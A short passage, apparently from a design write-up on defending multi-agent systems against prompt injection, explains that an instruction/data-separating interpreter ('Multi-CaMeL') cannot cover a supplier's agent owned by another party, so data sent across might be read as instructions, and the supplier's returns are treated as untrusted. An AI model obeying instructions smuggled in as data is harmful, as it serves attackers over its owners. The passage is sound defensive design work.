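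Multi-CaMeL relies on every agent's interpreter to keep instructions and data apart, which is a problem when agents have different owners. The help desk's owner can install that interpreter on its own three agents, but A2A doesn't let it see inside the supplier's agent. Even if the owner sends a laptop order clearly labelled as data, it can't know whether the supplier's planning model would read the order as an instruction. It can, however, treat everything the supplier's agent returns as untrusted without the supplier's cooperation.
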